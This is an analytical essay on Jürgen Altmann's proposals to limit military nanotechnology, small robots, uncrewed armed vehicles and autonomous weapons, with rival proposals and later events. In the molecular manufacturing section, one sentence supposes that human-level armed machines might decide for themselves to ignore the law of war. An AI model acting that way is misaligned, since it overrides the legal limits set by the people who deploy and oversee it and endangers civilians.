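### Small robots: choosing a size

Small robots would make something like Gubrud's sabotage scenario possible without assemblers or self-copying machines. They could wait beside command posts or communications equipment, ready to attack or to guide other weapons. Altmann expected that commanders unsure of the robots' purpose would become nervous and program their own machines to react quickly. A mistake on one side could then set off a chain of attacks.

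Robots without weapons also scored badly, because they could eavesdrop, carry poison or damage a power station from inside. Banning only armed robots would make little sense, and inspectors could not easily tell them from unarmed ones. Altmann therefore ignored weapons, computers and the degree of autonomy, and based the rule on whether an object moves by itself and how big it is, both of which an inspector can see. The rule would also cover animals under artificial control, such as insects with implants.

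Altmann chose a size limit of 0.2–0.5 metres for practical reasons. The torpedoes, cruise missiles and drones that armed forces already used were longer than a metre, so the limit would not require anyone to scrap them, and a 20-centimetre robot is easy to see. He thought it improbable that a state could secretly jump from half-metre robots to fully artificial ones smaller than a millimetre, so inspectors would have some warning. They would still carry portable microscopes from the start, mainly because someone might modify small insects much sooner.

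Altmann included civilian robots in the ban because a military ban could not last if anyone could buy the same machines. He reviewed the likely civilian uses and found that few needed a very small robot. Larger machines would be better at monitoring pollution or tracking endangered animals, and fixed sensors could monitor traffic. He allowed exceptions for the remaining uses, with conditions such as a licence, a maximum number, a short range or a power cable. A robot for inspecting pipes, for example, does not need to move freely outside them.

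Because the rule is simple, it also covers many harmless machines. Hobbyists could not use robots below the size limit outdoors, and inspectors would need access to companies, police forces and biological laboratories. Altmann is also inconsistent about toys. He wanted no exception for them, but suggested elsewhere that toy robots should not be smaller than about 20 centimetres, which fits the general ban only if negotiators choose the lowest limit in his range.

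### Armed vehicles: why "without crew"

Altmann had two main objections to armed autonomous vehicles. The first was legal. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when someone is wounded or trying to surrender. He thought a machine would need roughly human intelligence to do this, and did not expect such a machine for at least a decade. The second was about stability. When such vehicles face each other at short range, each side gains by firing first, and a false alarm could start a battle before anyone had time to intervene.

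Altmann proposed a ban on "re-usable armed, mobile systems without crew", which covers vehicles that a person steers and fires from a distance as well as autonomous ones. He gave two reasons for including remotely controlled vehicles. A state could deploy many of them and later secretly switch them to autonomous operation, which would be relatively simple. Also, an inspector looking at a vehicle from outside can see whether it has room for a crew and whether it carries a gun, but would find it very hard to tell who or what controls it.

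Altmann used the word "re-usable" to exclude cruise missiles, which many countries already had, because he did not want a ban on new weapons to also require destroying old ones. The ban would still have required the United States to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. He would have allowed unarmed vehicles but limited their numbers, because an army might replace a robot's mechanical arm with a gun.

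Altmann proposed a fallback in case governments refused such a ban. Crewless tanks and aircraft would count towards the limits in the CFE Treaty, whose definitions do not mention crews. The treaty defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres, so negotiators would have to add new categories for lighter vehicles and walking robots. States would also promise that a person would always decide when to aim and fire.

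Nobody could verify that promise in advance, because software controls the firing and its owner could easily change it after an inspection. Altmann considered checking the software far too intrusive, since it would give foreign inspectors access to the inner workings of a state's weapons. He did not see this as a strong objection, because most of the law of war has the same weakness. No inspector can establish beforehand that an army will spare its prisoners, but the rule against killing them still sets a standard for judging the army's conduct.

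This addresses the legal objection better than the one about stability. Investigators can examine an unlawful killing afterwards, but their findings would come too late to offset the speed a rival gains at the start of a war by secretly letting its machines fire on their own. Altmann partly conceded this, writing that the rule would be difficult to uphold among large numbers of crewless machines watching and threatening each other. He took that difficulty as a further reason for strict numerical limits.

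### Molecular manufacturing

In the 2005 report, Altmann sets molecular manufacturing aside as speculative, for lack of space. In section 6.2 of the book, he applies the ten criteria to it in a way he calls "general and cursory".

The results are bad in all three groups. On stability, Altmann mostly followed Gubrud, who called the pressure to start first "early advantage instability". Altmann also pointed out that a treaty capping numbers becomes pointless when states can make almost unlimited weapons at little cost, and that a single exported copy of a self-replicating weapon could become billions.

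Altmann did find one possible improvement. If the technology led to artificial intelligence at or above the human level, armed machines might reliably recognise civilians and soldiers trying to surrender. But he added that such machines might also decide for themselves to ignore the law.

Altmann's seven areas of limits include none on molecular manufacturing, Gubrud's main concern, because nobody knew how it would work or when it might arrive. He expected that such limits would have to come early and cover practically every civilian and military use, since even a small loophole could defeat them. States might also have to confine assemblers to a few installations. As an immediate step, he recommended a scientific study of whether the technology was feasible.

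### Inspections and national armed forces

Altmann proposed the size limits partly to keep verification manageable. He warned in the book that if states failed to ban the smallest mobile machines, they might never be able to limit the number of these machines by traditional methods. The machines could be cheap enough to make in huge quantities, and inspectors would have to search almost everywhere to count them.

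At the end of both works, Altmann wrote that people in democracies already accept intrusive inspections of workplaces and company accounts, and let the police search for evidence of crimes. He thought that small and widespread technologies would require similar powers between countries. He could imagine companies accepting this despite worries about their commercial secrets. He expected armed forces to resist much more strongly, because they rely on secrecy and on using new technology before their opponents do.

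Altmann concluded that if only very strict inspections can contain the new weapons, and such inspections would stop armed forces from doing their job, then "security can no longer be reliably ensured by national armed forces". States would have to strengthen international institutions and criminal law, and move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force that could prevent or punish attacks. Like Gubrud, he arrived at a form of common security, but expected states to reduce their reliance on their own forces step by step.

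## The dispute over whether limits were needed and could work

Altmann's limits would have required the United States to give up more than any other country, because it was ahead in most of the technologies on his list. He therefore had to explain why the United States should accept them. Other writers disagreed with him about how much of nanotechnology a treaty should cover and whether inspectors could enforce one.

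### The case for keeping a lead

A state with the best technology can hope to deter its enemies or defeat them with few losses of its own. American defence policy has relied on this since the Cold War. Limits hold back the leading side and bind only governments that keep their word. Altmann cites the Foresight Institute's warning, in its safety guidelines of 2000, that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

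New weapons may also help a country defend itself. Ibrügger (2005), in *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, quotes Scott Pace of the RAND Corporation, who thought small, cheap anti-tank weapons might let a few infantry defeat large armoured assaults. The war in Ukraine supports his view. Ukrainian soldiers have destroyed Russian tanks worth millions of dollars with explosive drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Russia uses such drones too, but an effective ban would have taken a cheap defence away from the weaker side. Altmann had seen no sign that the new technology would favour defence.

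Altmann replied that a lead in weapons does not last. Other states would get the same weapons through exports and technology transfer, or by copying the American example, and metal-free guns and tiny robots would then threaten the United States. Armed drones spread this way. The United States began firing missiles from Predators in 2001, and dozens of countries now own armed drones.

His second reply was that the United States faced little competition, so it could hold back while governments negotiated. This was truer of military spending than of the science behind it. Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, noted that China's nanotechnology budget was only $100 million smaller than that of the American national programme. An army can draw on civilian research, so American restraint would probably have left less time for negotiation than Altmann's comparison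 of military budgets suggests.

There was a precedent for unilateral restraint. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which helped to produce the 1972 international convention banning such weapons. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing it.

Altmann's third reply concerned terrorists, who cannot sign treaties. In his 2017 lecture slides, *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, he argues that they have too little money, too few engineers and too few places to test advanced weapons, so they depend on what states develop. The Houthi movement in Yemen built up its drone force with Iranian help, which fits his argument. But in 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from quadcopters sold in shops. A limit on armies alone would not have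 stopped that, though Altmann's proposed ban on small robots also covered civilian ones.

### Other ways to use the lead

Drexler doubted that traditional arms control could cope with molecular manufacturing. He wanted the leading democracies to build an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected that such a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system can attack its own body. Altmann added that nobody had shown why defensive machines should beat offensive ones.

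Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, wanted the United States to lead in setting up international control. He took up a plan from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank. An international organisation would develop a secure "nanofactory" before anyone else did, then give copies to countries around the world, starting with the poorest. Internal locks would prevent each factory from making forbidden products, and it would destroy itself if anyone tried to open the protected parts. Countries that received copies would have less reason to run their own programmes.

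Vandermolen rejected an American monopoly because a national programme might fall behind an international one and would make the United States more unpopular. He thought doing nothing was the riskiest choice, since several countries would probably develop the technology and then enter an arms race. He also thought a research ban would fail because almost everyone would want the technology, including poor countries that needed clean water and cheap housing.

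Vandermolen's plan offers states something in return for accepting control. But it works only if the organisation wins the race, and it puts an extremely dangerous machine within reach of every government and many criminals. He expected constant attempts to break the locks. If thieves succeeded in getting a factory that could copy itself, replacing the compromised factories would not help.

Ibrügger, a German politician, recommended less than Altmann did. He fully supported Altmann's call for a verification protocol to the biological weapons convention, and thought new sensors could help enforce both that convention and the one on chemical weapons. He also wanted governments to coordinate national and international rules. He described Altmann's proposed bans on small missiles, small sensors and armed uncrewed systems without endorsing them individually. A German parliamentary study that he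 cites went further on self-replication, calling for preventive measures, such as a ban on systems that could copy themselves in the natural environment, unless scientists could show that self-replicating nanorobots were impossible.

### Howard's Inner Space Treaty

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, wanted to control the technology as a whole. He feared that by the time anyone could identify a nanotechnological weapon of mass destruction, it would be too late to stop it. He pointed out that most physicists in the 1930s doubted they could release large amounts of energy from the atom, and that even after the discovery of fission in 1938, Niels Bohr and others doubted a practical bomb was possible. Howard also thought it hard to separate defence from attack. When the US Army paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop protective clothing for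 soldiers, the director of the new institute invited people to imagine an enemy's reaction to armoured troops who could leap over 20-foot walls.

He sketched two treaties, which the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* reprints in full. The first follows the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost clause by clause, but replaces outer space with "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. It would let all states explore inner space for peaceful purposes, ban them from developing nanotechnological weapons, and open every nanotechnology facility to inspection. The second would ban all exploration and engineering of inner space and set up an organisation to enforce the ban.

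Altmann shared Howard's aim but called his method "grossly inappropriate". Few countries launch rockets, and others can see a launch from thousands of kilometres away. Atoms and molecules are everywhere, so inspectors would have to visit an enormous number of places. Some of the borrowed clauses, such as the promise of free access to "all areas of the nanosphere", also make little sense in their new setting. Altmann's main objection was that the total ban ignored a century of existing work on atoms and molecules, including microelectronics and molecular biology. The Foresight Institute, in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, commented that such a ban, if anyone could enforce it, would halt essentially all scientific and technological advance.

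An example from Altmann's own book shows that Howard's second treaty would have become absurd within two years of his article, because it would have outlawed the newest computer chips. Nanotechnology begins below 100 nanometres, and the semiconductor industry expected the features on its chips to shrink to 90 nanometres in 2004.

Howard offered his drafts as sketches to start a debate, and he knew the first one had gaps. He asked how inspectors could establish the purpose of a piece of research, or check a company without exposing its secrets, and did not claim to know. His general ban on hostile uses has one advantage over Altmann's list of banned devices, because it would also cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological agents according to their purpose. But "nanotechnological weapon" is a much vaguer category than "biological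 weapon", and could include a rifle with a new coating on its barrel. Altmann's narrower rules are better for inspectors because they specify what to look for.

### Civilian laboratories and dual use

Dual use complicates even narrow rules, because the same technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. The same particle might carry a medicine or a poison into a cell, and the equipment for making it could fit in a small laboratory. Companies would resist inspection for fear of losing their secrets, and governments would hesitate to burden an industry they were funding.

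In a 2006 review of Altmann's book for Forum on Physics & Society, Matthew Sharp wrote that many people would raise a related objection, that nobody can develop the good technologies without the bad ones. He did not accept this as an excuse, because scientists had won their funding by promising useful products and so, in his view, could not disclaim responsibility for harmful ones. He called the book a clear framework for judging new technology and noted that Altmann had made his proposals more practical by exempting devices already in use. Sharp's argument addresses scientists' responsibility, but inspectors would still have to distinguish medicines from weapons.

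Altmann answered the 99.99% objection by pointing out that no treaty has perfect verification. He said governments should ask whether undetected cheating would be more dangerous than having no limits, and who is likely to cheat, since most of the countries that worried the United States were not leaders in high technology. For laboratory inspections, he suggested starting from the draft protocol to the biological weapons convention. Its "managed access" rules allowed a company to hide commercial secrets from inspectors if it showed in some other way that it was complying.

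This is the right test, but Altmann chose an unlucky model. Talks on the protocol had collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports him better. Its inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants since the 1990s, so industry can tolerate foreign inspection. However, a small laboratory that changes its work every few months would be much harder to check than a chemical plant, which is large and makes mostly well-known products.

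### Breakout and the value of a few hours

Molecular manufacturing would make verification harder still, because a state could break out of a treaty so quickly. Suppose inspectors can prove no country has a hidden stock of replicators larger than one kilogram. If a stock of that size doubled every fifteen minutes, as Gubrud thought possible, it would reach about a million tonnes after thirty doublings, or seven and a half hours. A country that had been keeping the treaty could therefore have an overwhelming arsenal within a day.

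Better inspection would help little if production doubled every 15 minutes. If inspectors could find a gram instead of a kilogram, a cheat would have to start with a thousandth of the material. Making up the difference would take ten more doublings, or two and a half hours. If production doubled once a year, it would take ten years.

Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology reviewed Altmann's book in *Nanotechnology at War* (2007). As quoted in *The nanobot will always get through*, a post on the history blog Airminded, he thought the book's most controversial thesis was that only global governance above the nation state could deal with nanotechnology's military consequences. Altmann was more cautious than this suggests, since he drew that conclusion only if armed forces could not tolerate the inspections required.

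The historian who writes Airminded observed that people had called for world authorities against the bomber and then the atomic bomb, but the world had survived without one. He did not find this very reassuring, since a threat that really required unity might still come. Treder replied in the comments that cooperation short of world government had achieved a good deal. He counted only eight nuclear powers six decades after the invention of the atomic bomb.

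In *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Foresight Institute complained instead that the book's description of molecular nanotechnology was "very seriously out of date". This matters little for Altmann's specific limits, because none of them depends on molecular manufacturing.

The permanent monitors Gubrud proposed guard against breakout much better than occasional visits, because they can raise the alarm as soon as a factory starts making weapons. But a kilogram of replicators would fit in a shoebox, and monitors at known factories would not detect one hidden elsewhere. Even an immediate alarm would leave governments only a few hours to agree on a response. If they prepared an automatic response instead, a false alarm might start a war.

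Gubrud expected early replicators to need special raw materials. This might make them easier to control, because inspectors could monitor the supply as they do with enriched uranium. Vandermolen considered building this dependence into his nanofactories, but saw that it would defeat the aim of making the technology freely available.

Gubrud's proposal for permanent monitoring works poorly against replicators that double in minutes, but far better against the slower automation that he expected from artificial general intelligence. New mines, power stations and robot factories are visible from space, and they grow slowly enough that governments would have time to argue, investigate and respond after monitors detected them.

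### What happened to the proposed limits

Most of Altmann's proposals never had a chance to fail, because governments did not adopt them.

| Proposed limit | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on reusable armed vehicles without crews | Never negotiated one | Never adopted; armed drones spread widely |
| Ban on robots smaller than 0.2–0.5 m | Never negotiated one | Never adopted; armies and consumers bought small drones |
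| No firing without a human decision | Began international talks in 2014 | No treaty by the end of 2025 |
| Verification protocol for biological weapons | Negotiated until 2001 | Talks failed; never adopted |
| Preserve and extend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Kept the treaty for years, but never added categories for crewless weapons | The original treaty broke down; the extension was never tried |

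The CFE Treaty is the clearest case of an arms limit that states adopted and later abandoned. Its members destroyed tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other heavy weapons and opened their bases to inspectors. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, during a dispute over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended the treaty too. The collapse is evidence that political conflict can destroy a treaty even when inspectors can verify compliance, since neither drones nor a failure to find tanks caused it.

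The spread of drones shows weaknesses in Altmann's proposed rules, though it cannot show that a ban would have failed, since none was in force. Many of the explosive drones used in Ukraine have frames about 30 to 40 centimetres across. A ban on drones smaller than half a metre would have covered them, but a ban on those smaller than 20 centimetres would not. His separate ban on armed vehicles would not have covered them, because it applied only to reusable vehicles and these drones are destroyed when they attack.

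Altmann also underestimated civilian demand. He thought few people would need a small flying robot, but hobbyists, photographers and farmers bought them in large numbers. Soldiers then used the same models to scout and to drop bombs. Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024. A ban might have been possible in 2006, before this market existed, but by the 2020s it would have meant taking a popular product from its owners, which supports Altmann's argument for acting early.

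States have accepted preventive limits before. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before these weapons were widely used. But blinding lasers were a narrow category that few commanders thought they needed, whereas drones had become central to how armies fight.

### Autonomous weapons

Altmann and Gubrud were still concerned with stability when they later turned their attention to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Altmann helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Gubrud joined its campaign for a ban.

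By the time of Altmann's 2017 lecture, armed drones were common, and the two men had a scheme for banning autonomous weapons while allowing remotely controlled ones, a retreat from Altmann's earlier proposal to ban both. Gubrud had presented the scheme at the United Nations in 2014. Each weapon system would record its sensor data, communications and commands. The owner would also keep a short code calculated from each record, and the two would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. If other states suspected a violation, a treaty organisation could demand the records and check whether a person had ordered the attack.

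The scheme avoids inspecting software and would make violations harder to deny, but it works only after an attack. It also faces a new difficulty from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Engineers have responded with software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight on its own. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to let the software do more, even if the records might later reveal it. A drone that explodes also destroys any record on board, so the operator would have to keep the evidence.

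Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in 2026. The parties decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty that nearly all the others want. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 countries voted for further talks in December 2024, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

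In a summary of a 2005 lecture, Altmann suggested that Europe might bring the United States, Russia and China into such discussions. He also argued that other countries could conclude treaties without the United States if necessary, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would avoid a veto and might create a standard that influenced countries outside the treaty. But such a treaty would do little for stability between the major military powers if they stayed out. In 2025, several European countries bordering Russia also began to leave the landmine treaty because they felt they needed mines again.
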